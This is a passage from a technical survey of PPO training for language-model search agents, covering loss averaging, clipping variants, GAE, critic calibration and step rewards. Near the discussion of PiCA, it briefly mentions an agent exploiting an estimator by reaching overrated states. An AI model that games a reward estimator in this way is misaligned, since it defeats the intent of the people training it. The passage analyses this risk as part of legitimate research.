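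Researchers disagree about whether it is better to average over trajectories or over tokens. According to *DAPO*, averaging over trajectories penalised long, poor answers too weakly, and the mathematics model's answers grew longer, some with gibberish and repeated words. Switching to tokens raised its score on the AIME 2024 competition only from 41% to 42%, but also made training steadier. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, says that averaging over trajectories can instead push the model towards shorter answers, because short correct answers get larger updates.

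Work on agents tends to favour averaging over trajectories. *EviRover* (2026), on agents that examine images, argues that averaging over tokens undoes the balancing of successes against failures whenever length and advantage are correlated. A few very long runs can also dominate a step. In the example, two runs with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 have an effective sample size of about 1.2 (one divided by the sum of the squared weights). *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method that trains agents without ratio clipping, averages over trajectories for the same reason.

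These positions are compatible if outputs run long for different reasons in the two settings. A mathematics answer that runs on into gibberish should be penalized heavily, but a search may be long because the question was hard, and penalizing every query in it could teach the agent to stop searching too soon. The one-point gain in mathematics is too small to settle the question for search agents.

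The weight of each search also depends on what the code treats as a "trajectory". In *ARLArena* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues split each run into single turns before training and average over the turns. A search with five turns then has five times the weight of a search with one, however many tokens each turn contains.

### The 2017 experiments

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with a KL penalty, which also keeps the new policy close to the old one. The penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence between the two policies from the weighted advantage. The trainer either fixes β or adjusts it after each update to keep the divergence near a chosen target, halving β if the divergence is below two thirds of the target and doubling it if the divergence is above 1.5 times the target.

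They trained small networks, with two layers of 64 units, for a million time steps on each of the seven simulated robot tasks. Each score below averages 21 runs, three per task, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

| Objective | Scores |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping | 0.76 (ε = 0.1), 0.82 (ε = 0.2), 0.70 (ε = 0.3) |
| Adjusted KL penalty | 0.68 (target 0.003), 0.74 (target 0.01), 0.71 (target 0.03) |
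| Fixed KL penalty | 0.62 (β = 0.3), 0.71 (β = 1), 0.72 (β = 3), 0.69 (β = 10) |

The main difference in scores is between limiting the policy update and not limiting it at all. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored higher than every KL penalty, but clipping with ε = 0.3 scored lower than the best setting of either kind of penalty. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs. The choice of ε mattered about as much as the choice between clipping and a KL penalty.

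PPO learned quickly in a comparison of three algorithms on 49 Atari games. It had the highest average reward over the whole of training on 30 games, while ACER, a more complicated method that reuses old data, had the highest on 18. But ACER did better by the end of training, with the highest average reward over the last 100 episodes on 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO.

### How much came from the code

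Three years later, Engstrom and colleagues found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the paper had left out or barely described. They included scaling the rewards, normalising the observations, initialising the networks in a particular way, lowering the learning rate during training and clipping the critic's predictions. TRPO, the older method with an explicit limit on KL divergence, did not have these additions in earlier comparisons.

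Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained PPO and TRPO with and without the additions, to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the additions. They also trained a version of PPO that had no ratio clipping but used the best combination of additions they could find. Each figure is an average reward over at least 80 agents on a simulated walking or hopping task.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
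|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping, tuned additions | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Much of the benefit that people had credited to clipping came from additions to the code around it. On Hopper, these additions raised PPO's reward by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while swapping one algorithm for the other made much less difference. With the additions, TRPO clearly beat PPO on Humanoid.

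Engstrom and colleagues also conclude that PPO can do well without clipping. Their figures support this for Hopper and Humanoid, where the 95% intervals with and without clipping overlap. On Walker2d the intervals don't overlap (3,157–3,426 with clipping, 2,701–3,024 without), so clipping seems to have helped there.

The result seems to conflict with the −0.39 from 2017, but the earlier test kept the other settings fixed when it removed clipping, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for new ones. In all three tasks, the best settings they found without clipping included a cap on gradient size and a learning rate five to eight times lower than PPO's. The smaller steps may have helped keep the policy from changing too much in each update, which is the purpose of clipping.

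Some of the nine additions have no close counterpart in a language model, which starts from trained parameters and reads tokens instead of joint angles. Others carry over, such as clipping the critic's predictions as well as the ratio, which both *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and *ClueFlow* do. The additions can also conflict with an agent's reward design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends rescaling the advantages in each batch to steady the size of the gradient, but *ClueFlow* turns this off because it would change the size of the fixed bonuses that the agent earns for useful search steps.

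### Separate upper and lower limits

A single ε allows the same relative change in both directions. *DAPO* instead uses an upper range of 0.28 and a lower one of 0.2, so a token with a positive advantage keeps its gradient until the ratio exceeds 1.28, and a token with a negative advantage keeps its gradient until the ratio falls below 0.8.

A relative limit treats likely and unlikely tokens very differently. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit never takes effect. Training can therefore make likely tokens nearly certain while unlikely ones gain little, until the model's attempts at a question are almost identical. For a search agent, the unlikely token might be the first word of a query it rarely tries.

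A higher limit helps a rare token gradually, over many batches. If every batch raised the rare token's probability exactly to the limit, it would pass 0.5 after 22 batches with an upper range of 0.2 and after 16 with 0.28. When ByteDance's researchers raised the limit, the model's outputs stayed more varied and its AIME score rose from 36% to 38%. They kept the lower range unchanged because they expected widening it to drive some tokens' probabilities to zero.

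Qi and colleagues' tests on a smaller model complicate this advice. The researchers removed the limits only for tokens that the behaviour policy had given a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept the outputs varied but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the reward later fell as the outputs lost variety. Removing both limits worked best.

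### An extra bound for negative advantages

The clipped objective puts no useful bound on a token's gradient when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large. In that case the minimum selects the unclipped term ρ_t A_t, whose gradient grows with the ratio. If a logged token had a probability of 0.01 and now has one of 0.5, the ratio is 50, and in a failed run the token's gradient has 50 times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

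Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training an agent for the mobile game *Honor of Kings*. Their system collected games on hundreds of thousands of processor cores, and the policies that had produced the data could differ considerably from the one in training. For negative advantages they added a further bound, in a method called dual-clip PPO:

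L_t = max( min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t ), c A_t )

They set c to 3 and ε to 0.2. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 1.5, the objective is still −1.5 and the gradient remains. With a ratio of 50, the objective is −3 instead of −50. In the mask form, this adds the condition that M_t = 0 if A_t < 0 and ρ_t > c.

Dual clipping removes the gradient from a token beyond the bound, rather than keeping a gradient with a weight of 3. These tokens have negative advantages but have become much more likely, and the minimum was there to let the update reverse such changes. Dual clipping gives up that correction in the most extreme cases so that a few tokens can't dominate an update.

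Ye and colleagues' agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against strong players, but they did not report testing the extra bound by itself. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) later compared dual clipping with standard PPO in the same game and found dual clipping slightly better.

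## Advantage estimates and the critic

The clipped objective needs an advantage for every token the model wrote. Jin and colleagues computed these advantages from their critic's predictions using generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the critic's prediction errors.

### From prediction errors to advantages

The critic estimates the value of a state, which Lehmann defines as the expected return from that state when the policy chooses every later action. The return is the sum of the remaining rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. People who train language models commonly set γ to 1, so a late success counts as much as an early one. With an exact-match reward, the value is the probability that the run will succeed.

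The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. In a single run the two sides seldom match, and the gap is the critic's one-step prediction error:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here V is the critic's prediction. If the critic is exactly right, the average of δ_t over everything that could follow an action equals the advantage of that action.

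Suppose each turn in the three-turn "Revenge" search counts as one action, and the critic predicts a 0.3 chance of success at the start, 0.5 after the first passage and 0.8 after the second. The run succeeds, and γ is 1.

| Turn | Prediction before the turn | What follows | Error δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | prediction of 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | prediction of 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | reward of 1 | 0.2 |

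The first error, 0.2, is an estimate of the first query's advantage that relies on the critic for everything after the first passage. Adding the second error gives 0.5, which relies on the critic only after the second passage. Adding all three gives 0.7, which uses the observed reward. The intermediate predictions cancel: (0.5 − 0.3) + (0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8) = 1 − 0.3.

GAE is a weighted average of these sums. The first sum has weight 1 − λ, the second has weight (1 − λ)λ, and so on, and the last sum has the remaining weight. At λ = 0.95 the weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, so the first query's advantage is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.0475 × 0.5 + 0.9025 × 0.7 = 0.6655.

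The average has a simpler form, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, derived for training simulated robots. The error δ_t appears in every sum, so its weights add up to 1. The next error appears in every sum except the first, so its weights add up to λ. Each later error loses another factor of λ, and with the discount included this gives

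A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The next table applies the formula to the successful run and to one that matches it until the last turn, when the agent misreads the second passage and answers wrongly.

| Final reward | λ | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.6655 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
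| 0 | 0.95 | −0.237 | −0.46 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

At λ = 1, which Jin and colleagues used, every advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. Training on the failed run then makes both queries less likely, although they found the right passages. Setting λ = 0 still credits the queries and penalizes only the answer, which is better as long as the critic's predictions of 0.5 and 0.8 are accurate.

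### Bias and variance

A low λ is risky when the critic is wrong. Suppose again that the agent is equally likely to choose a query that succeeds 90% of the time or one that succeeds 70% of the time. The critic correctly predicts 0.8 before the choice, but then predicts 0.7 after the better query and 0.9 after the worse one.

At λ = 0, the better query gets an advantage of −0.1 in every run and the worse one gets +0.1. This error is bias, and collecting more runs doesn't reduce it because every run repeats it. At λ = 1, the advantages average +0.1 for the better query and −0.1 for the worse one, which is right even though the critic is wrong. But the advantage in any single run is far from that average, so the estimate has high variance. Values of λ in between mix bias and variance. If the agent answers straight after the query, the better query's expected advantage is 0.2λ − 0.1, so it has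 the right sign only when λ is above 0.5.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance because it can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited training data. They also point out that a λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 causes it even with a perfect critic, since it undervalues rewards that come late.

A larger batch reduces variance and leaves bias as it was, so the best λ depends on the batch size. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, express this through the direction of the update. Let c be the cosine similarity between an estimator's average gradient and the true gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way. Let ν be the estimator's noise relative to the size of its average gradient, and B the number of runs in a batch. The expected similarity between one batch's gradient and the true one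 is then about

c / √(1 + ν/B)

In an invented example, a biased estimator has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and an unbiased one has ν = 1,000. On a batch of 64 runs, the biased estimator reaches 0.50 and the unbiased one 0.25. On a batch of 4,096 runs, the unbiased estimator reaches 0.90 and the biased one 0.79.

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern. On mathematics problems, a 3B model that relied heavily on its critic used small batches efficiently. But with 1,024 or more runs per batch, it scored lower than a model trained with a group baseline, which replaces the critic with the average reward of several attempts at the same question. Models that relied less on the critic matched the group baseline at those batch sizes.

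### The final reward in a long run

With three turns, λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 give nearly the same advantages. But when each token is an action, each advantage can sum hundreds or thousands of errors. At λ = 0.99, the weight of an error halves every 69 tokens. After 1,000 tokens, the final error has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and it is the only error that includes the actual reward. The advantages of the first tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

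The same decay can harm the critic's training. Many trainers set the critic's target for each state to A_t + V(s_t), the GAE advantage plus the old prediction. At λ = 1 this is the run's observed return. At a lower λ, the target for an early token consists mostly of the critic's predictions for later tokens, so the critic is trained on any errors in those predictions.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, met this problem when they trained a 32B Qwen model to reason at length about competition mathematics. They found a second problem in the critic's initialisation. Following common practice in RLHF, they had initialised it from a reward model, which was trained to score finished answers and gave low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's predictions therefore rose along the answer even when the reasoning had not improved. This added a small positive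 error at each step, and the errors accumulated most for the earliest tokens. Soon after training began, the model's answers became shorter and less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes and called the result value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. They first trained the critic alone, on answers from a fixed policy, until its predictions settled. Then they used a λ of 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They reasoned that variance harms the policy gradient more than the critic, which fits its predictions to observed rewards and can average out noise. On problems from the AIME competition, with an 8,000-token limit, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% and their best version scored 41.9%. The table shows how the score depended on the policy's λ, with the critic's fixed at 1.

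| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

At λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no direct weight at the start of a long answer, yet this setting clearly beat λ = 1. The reward can still affect the advantage estimates of early tokens through a critic that has learned to predict it. The version without separate λ values also scored 29.4%, which suggests that it used λ = 1 throughout and that the gain came from lowering the policy's λ.

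A fixed λ still treats short and long outputs differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore made it depend on length. The weights in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly how many tokens ahead the estimate looks before it relies on the critic. Setting this number to a fixed fraction or multiple α of the output length L gives

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The final error's weight at the first token is then (1 − 1/(αL))^L. For long outputs this is close to exp(−1/α), whatever the length.

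| α | λ for 1,000 tokens | λ for 10,000 tokens | Final error's weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | about 0.000000002 |
| 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | about 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | about 0.51 |

Yue and colleagues used α = 0.05, with which their advantage estimate covers about 500 tokens ahead in a 10,000-token answer, compared with 20 at a fixed λ of 0.95. At this α, the first token still does not get a usable share of the final reward. Their 32B model scored 60 on AIME 2024. The score fell to 45 without the length-adaptive λ, 33 without separate λ values for the policy and critic, and 11 without training the critic first. They report only one result for each removal, but three repeats of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, so chance is unlikely to explain drops of this size.

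### Keeping the critic accurate

Unlike a reward model, which stays fixed during training, the critic has to predict the success of a policy that keeps changing. In the usual procedure, described in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the trainer adjusts the critic after each batch to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and their targets. If the critic lags behind the policy, it predicts how an older version of the agent would have done.

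Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the lag by updating the critic twice for every policy update. They trained a 30B Qwen model that could run Python code on mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem and α = 1.5. With a single critic update, accuracy on the BeyondAIME benchmark was 69.8% instead of 74.8%. To check the critic, they tracked its explained variance:

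EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

where R is the observed return. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that gives every state the same value scores 0. After about 400 steps, the critic with two updates had clearly higher explained variance.

Retrieved passages cause a further problem for GAE. If it steps through a 500-token passage one token at a time at λ = 0.99, later errors lose more than 99% of their weight on the way back to the query. Hou and colleagues skip the passage and link the last token of one turn directly to the first token of the next:

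δ = r + γ V(first token of the next turn) − V(last token of this turn)

In the "Revenge" run, if the critic's prediction stays at 0.3 while the model writes its first query, the query's last token gets credit for the whole rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Hou and colleagues' ablations don't isolate the effect of this change, but the reasoning behind it applies directly to search.

A critic's estimates can also be consistently too high or too low. *Start Classifying* (2026) examined a critic trained on squared error with λ = 1. In this setting, a success has an advantage of 1 − V and a failure has −V. On AIME 2024, the advantages averaged +0.227 for successes and −0.597 for failures. An accurate critic's advantages average zero overall, which would require about 72% of the attempts to have succeeded. The PPO model solved 34% of attempts at these problems, although the averages leave out problems that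 it always or never solved. The critic probably overestimated the chance of success, which would have made training penalize failures too much and reward successes too little.

The paper's remedy is to train the critic as a classifier over ranges of values. The critic assigns a probability to each of 101 bins between the lowest and highest values, and its prediction is the average of the bin values weighted by those probabilities. The target spreads its probability over neighbouring bins, so a near miss gives a smaller loss. The averages for successes and failures were then about +0.46 and −0.46.

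This is one of the few critic improvements that researchers have tested on a search agent. On Jin and colleagues' task, it raised a 7B model's average accuracy from 44.9% with the ordinary critic to 47.1%, and accuracy improved on all seven datasets. The largest gain, 5.6 points, was on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the improvement across all seven datasets is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

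### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Many of these fixes came from systems that changed several things at once. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, August 2026) added them one at a time in a test designed to expose faults in training. The test trained a 1.5B reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should bring the reward on such a small, solvable set close to 100%, so a failure points to the training procedure rather than to a weak model or a lack of successes to learn from.

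Each run lasted 1,500 iterations, and each iteration collected 1,024 attempts and took four gradient steps. Qi and colleagues also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, because a model can fit 1,460 problems while getting worse at others. Ordinary PPO failed the test because its reward rose at first and then collapsed, even at λ = 1, where an inaccurate critic does not bias the unclipped gradient. Qi and colleagues therefore changed the clip first, replacing PPO's objective with DPPO, which limits the change in a token's probability instead of the probability ratio.

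Training was then stable at λ = 1 but unstable again at λ = 0.99. Qi and colleagues kept 0.99 as a stress test for the next changes, since it lets the critic's errors into the policy's advantages. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row leaves out the reference answer.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| DPPO instead of PPO | no collapse at λ = 1; still unstable at λ = 0.99 |
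| Critic's predictions confined to the reward range | stable at λ = 0.99, with reward approaching 1 |
| Critic trained on the observed reward | steadier and faster learning |
| Raw advantages instead of normalised ones | similar training reward, better AIME accuracy |
| Reference answer shown to the critic | faster learning, but AIME accuracy peaks earlier and then falls |
| Length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4 | faster than λ = 1, without the marked AIME decline seen at λ = 0.99 |

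**Bounded values.** A critic usually ends in a linear layer, which can output any number. If it predicts 1.4 when the highest possible reward is 1, then at λ = 1 even a successful run gets an advantage of −0.4, and training makes its tokens less likely. Qi and colleagues pass the layer's output z through an arctangent. For rewards between 0 and 1 the prediction is

V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

which always lies between 0 and 1. A search agent with an exact-match reward could use the same formula. If its trainer also subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference model, as Jin and colleagues do, the lower limit would have to allow for that penalty.

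Qi and colleagues initially measured the critic's explained variance against targets that contained the critic's own old predictions, which are easy to match even when they are wrong. Explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. When they used the observed reward as the target instead, explained variance fell to a believable level and training improved. Explained variance is therefore informative only when the target R is the reward the run actually earned.

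Many PPO implementations normalise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This causes trouble once the policy is nearly perfect. Suppose 98 of 100 runs succeed and the critic correctly predicts 0.98 for all of them. Each success has an advantage of +0.02 and each failure −0.98. The standard deviation is 0.14, so normalising turns these into +0.14 and −7. The updates should be shrinking at this stage, but normalising makes every advantage about seven times larger, including those of the two failures, which may be due to chance.

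Subtracting the mean can also reverse an advantage's sign. If the critic underestimates the policy and the batch's advantages average +0.3, a success with an advantage of +0.2 ends up at −0.1. Subtracting the mean can offset a critic error that is the same in every state, but not errors that differ between states. *Start Classifying* says that normalising does not remove the imbalance between its average advantages of +0.227 and −0.597, but in a batch with equal numbers of successes and failures, subtracting the mean would change them to +0.412 and −0.412.

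**Extra information for the critic.** The trainer discards the critic after training, so the critic can read information that the policy will never see. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) sets out when this is safe. At λ = 1, the average gradient stays correct if, given the text so far, the extra information does not depend on the token the model is about to choose. A reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the run began, but the run's later search results and final reward do not. A critic that could see the final reward would predict it exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

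Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of task. The gain was largest on sudoku, where a 4B model filled in one cell per turn. A critic given the solved grid could check each move against it, while an ordinary critic would have had to solve much of the puzzle. A search agent's trainer already has the reference answers, so the critic could use them to check whether a retrieved passage names San Francisco. Like sudoku, search has many turns and a known answer, but a reference answer doesn't show which searches would lead to it, whereas the sudoku critic gets the complete solution.

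### Comparison with group baselines

Qi and colleagues compared their recipe with a group baseline and an existing critic method. The existing critic method had separate λ values and a length-adaptive λ, but still used unbounded predictions and normalised advantages. The group baseline used 16 attempts per problem, and the two critic methods used one attempt on correspondingly more problems, so every method trained on the same number of attempts. All three used DPPO, so the comparison concerns only the advantage estimates.

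| Training task | Model | Full recipe against the group baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 40,300 mathematics problems | 1.5B | better |
| about 17,000 mathematics problems | Qwen3-30B-A3B | better |
| about 17,000 mathematics problems | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | about equal |
| open-ended prompts that a judge model scores against a rubric | Qwen3-4B-Base | faster, with similar final scores |

The recipe also beat the older critic method throughout. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older method stopped improving on AIME 2025 after 100 steps. Raw advantages brought only modest gains on the 40,300 problems, probably because the model was still far from solving them all. Giving the critic the reference answers improved AIME accuracy with this larger set, which carried less risk of overfitting than the set of 1,460 problems. Giving it the rubrics did not improve the final scores.

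In all of these tasks, the model writes one uninterrupted response without searching, so the critic never has to predict what a search engine will return. The comparison also counts attempts rather than computing time, so it leaves out the computation and memory needed to train and store the critic as a second model. These may be easier to justify for search agents, because each attempt includes several waits for the search engine, and a method that learns from single attempts doesn't need 16 per question.

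### Why clipping doesn't catch a wrong advantage

Clipping limits how far a batch can usefully move a token's probability in the direction given by its estimated advantage, but the objective includes no check on whether that direction is right.

In the three-token example, beginning the query with "XXXTentacion" had an advantage of −0.14. Suppose an error in the critic turns this into +0.14. Clipping does not reduce the error's effect on the first gradient step, and further steps can raise the token's probability from 0.3 to 0.36 before the clip removes its gradient. The next batch then starts from 0.36. If the critic keeps making the same mistake and the probability rises exactly to the limit in each batch, it reaches about 0.9 after six batches.

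The minimum in the objective normally reverses harmful changes, but it makes matters worse when the estimated advantage has the wrong sign. Suppose a token's estimated advantage is positive but its true advantage is negative. If updates from other runs correctly lower the token's ratio to 0.7, the objective pushes its probability back up.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the failed PPO run and VC-PPO used the same clipped objective and differed only in how they trained the critic and computed the advantages. Clipping did not stop the answers from getting shorter, because each update stayed within the permitted range but made the wrong tokens more likely.

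*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far PPO can remain from a policy that no small change would improve. The bound assumes raw advantages and a critic trained on observed returns. When γ = 1, the critic's error enters the bound through the factor 1 − λ^(H−1), where H is the number of actions in a run. The factor is 0 at λ = 1 and 1 at λ = 0. For the three-turn search at λ = 0.95 it is about 0.1, but for 1,000 tokens at λ = 0.99 it is 0.99996. The factor does not depend on the clip range, so narrowing that range would not reduce the bias that comes from the critic.

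## Credit for single search steps, and doing without a critic

An exact-match reward arrives once, at the end of a run, and doesn't show which query helped. At λ = 1, a wrong answer therefore counts against the good queries that came before it. These errors average out over many runs because good queries lead to success more often than bad ones, but longer searches need more runs.

Some researchers therefore estimate advantages for whole turns or reward individual search steps. Others remove the critic and compare several attempts at the same question. This saves memory but gives every turn in an attempt the same credit.

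### One value per turn

When token-level GAE skips over a retrieved passage, as in Hou and colleagues' method, the credit for a useful passage goes to the last token of the query and shrinks with each token further back. In a 100-token turn with λ = 0.95, the first token gets only about 0.6% of that credit, although the model may have decided what to search for in its first few words.

The context grows by one token at a time within a turn but by an entire passage between turns. In *Turn-PPO* (Findings of EACL 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that a critic trained on both kinds of step drifts towards averaged values, which makes the advantages less accurate. Their evidence is the agents' final scores, not a measurement of the critic's errors.

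The method treats each turn as one action. The critic makes one prediction per turn, at the last token before the model starts writing. GAE then adds up one prediction error per turn, as in the earlier three-turn example, and every token in a turn gets the same advantage. The method takes no more computation than token-level PPO, because the models process the same text.

Counting turns instead of tokens also makes lower values of γ and λ usable. Li and colleagues chose γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, which still gives the final reward of a three-turn run a weight of 0.79 at the first turn. If the same values were applied per token, the reward's weight at the start of a 1,000-token run would be about 10⁻⁵⁰. Li and colleagues conclude that token-level PPO must keep both values at 1. That rule is too strict for λ, since Yuan and colleagues got their best mathematics results with a token-level λ below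 1 after training the critic on full returns.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent searches for a product, picks its size and colour, and buys it. One instruction is to buy a large hoodie in "vintage camo" for under 60 dollars. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table shows average rewards.

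| Task | Model | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, without long reasoning | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, with long reasoning | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO scored higher in all five comparisons, but the gains on WebShop, the task closer to search, are small enough that chance could explain any one of them. The method also clips a single probability ratio for the whole turn, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the new advantages.

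### Rewards for useful searches

Turn-level advantages still rely on the critic to recognise that a passage helped. An intermediate reward supplies that information directly. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure and Credit*, added such rewards to Jin and colleagues' setup and called the result MT-PPO. After each run, a larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the transcript and the reference answer and scores every search. It gives 0.1 for correct tags (or −0.2 for incorrect ones) and 0.3 for relevant passages, then subtracts 0.1 for each search the agent has made so far. For correctly tagged searches, the scores are:

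| Search | Relevant passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| second | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| third | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The final answer earns 1 for an exact match. A correct answer after one relevant search therefore earns 1.3 in total, and a wrong answer after three relevant searches earns 0.6.

The trainer can add each score at the last token of its own turn, or merge all the scores into the final reward. With γ and λ at 1, as in this experiment, both choices give the same gradient on average, apart from the effects of clipping. Merging includes the rewards of earlier turns in the advantages of later tokens. Those rewards are already fixed by then, so they act like a baseline and don't change the average gradient, but they add noise. Rewarding each turn separately avoids this noise and gives the critic less to predict.

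A 7B base model trained with MT-PPO averaged 0.447 on exact match across the seven question-answering datasets, compared with 0.432 for Jin and colleagues' published agent. It scored higher on every dataset, with the largest gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 0.382 to 0.424. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because the MT-PPO agent used the required format 99.9% of the time and the earlier one 89.5%. PPO with merged rewards scored 0.429, but Wei and colleagues copied that figure from a paper that used a different reward, so it is weak evidence about where to place the rewards.

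Their Sokoban experiment is a better test of reward placement. A 3B vision-language model solved 38.3% of one-box puzzles when PPO used only the outcome reward, 50.8% with merged rewards and 65.6% with rewards at each turn. The result fits the argument about noise, although the puzzles lasted at most three turns.

### Progress as a change in the chance of success

A judge that scores each search separately may reward a passage that repeats what the agent already knows. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, instead reward the change in the estimated chance of a correct final answer. If f(t) is that chance after search t, the reward is

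log f(t) − log f(t−1)

In the "Revenge" search, f might rise from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0.8. The two searches would earn 0.51 and 0.47. Their total, 0.98, is the logarithm of 0.8/0.3, because the intermediate 0.5 cancels. A search that leaves f unchanged earns 0. If a misleading passage lowers f from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent loses 0.47, and it earns that back if a later search returns f to 0.8.

Detours therefore can't increase the total. Researchers call such rewards potential-based, and under certain conditions they leave the best policy unchanged. One condition is that the potential, here log f, ends at the same value in every run. An estimated chance of success doesn't meet this condition, so an agent can still gain by reaching states that the estimator overrates.

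The estimator is a separate 3B model. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 runs in which DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, had labelled the searches that produced a needed intermediate answer. They compared its judgments with the majority view of five people on 100 questions. The estimator agreed with the majority 91.6% of the time, and 90.5% on runs from an agent that had trained for 100 steps. This suggests that the agent had not learned to exploit the estimator by then, though training lasted up to 190 steps.

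With these rewards, a 7B instruction-tuned model averaged 0.426 on exact match, compared with 0.385 for Jin and colleagues' PPO agent. Liu and colleagues also changed the outcome reward to give partial credit for overlapping words, so the step rewards may not account for the whole difference. When they trained agents with up to ten searches, the average was 0.455 with step rewards and 0.429 with PPO, and scores were higher on all seven datasets. The gains were smaller on the live web. The agent scored 20.4 against 18.5 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and tied with Jin and colleagues' agent on WebWalker, a test of navigating websites.

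Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues list MT-PPO at 0.295 on the 7B instruction-tuned model, while Wei and colleagues report 0.447 on the 7B base model.

### Tracing credit back from the answer

*ClueFlow* deals with much longer searches, of up to 800 browser calls. Its agent keeps notes on evidence and candidate answers. After a run, GPT-5.5 checks the notes against the reference answer, and a matching program traces the useful evidence back to the pages it came from. The trainer then splits a small bonus of 0.03 among the turns that found those pages and another 0.03 among the turns that recorded useful notes, and gives 0.04 for a correct final answer.

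In one run, the agent had to name a two-day music and hot-air-balloon festival in Clark Global City in the Philippines. It earned 0.03 for opening the festival's Wikipedia page, 0.01 for each of three turns of note-taking, and 0.04 for the answer, "Aurora Music Festival". It earned nothing for an earlier turn on a different festival. The agent can also earn bonuses in a failed run. In one, it answered "Hum Awards" when the reference answer was "3rd Hum Awards", but still got 0.06 for finding and noting the third ceremony.

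The trainer adds the bonuses to the advantages, not the rewards. The critic therefore predicts only the outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −0.1 for an unfinished run. A turn also gets no credit for bonuses given to later turns.

The paper's settings are an example of current practice:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over each batch | 2 | clipping can act on the second pass |
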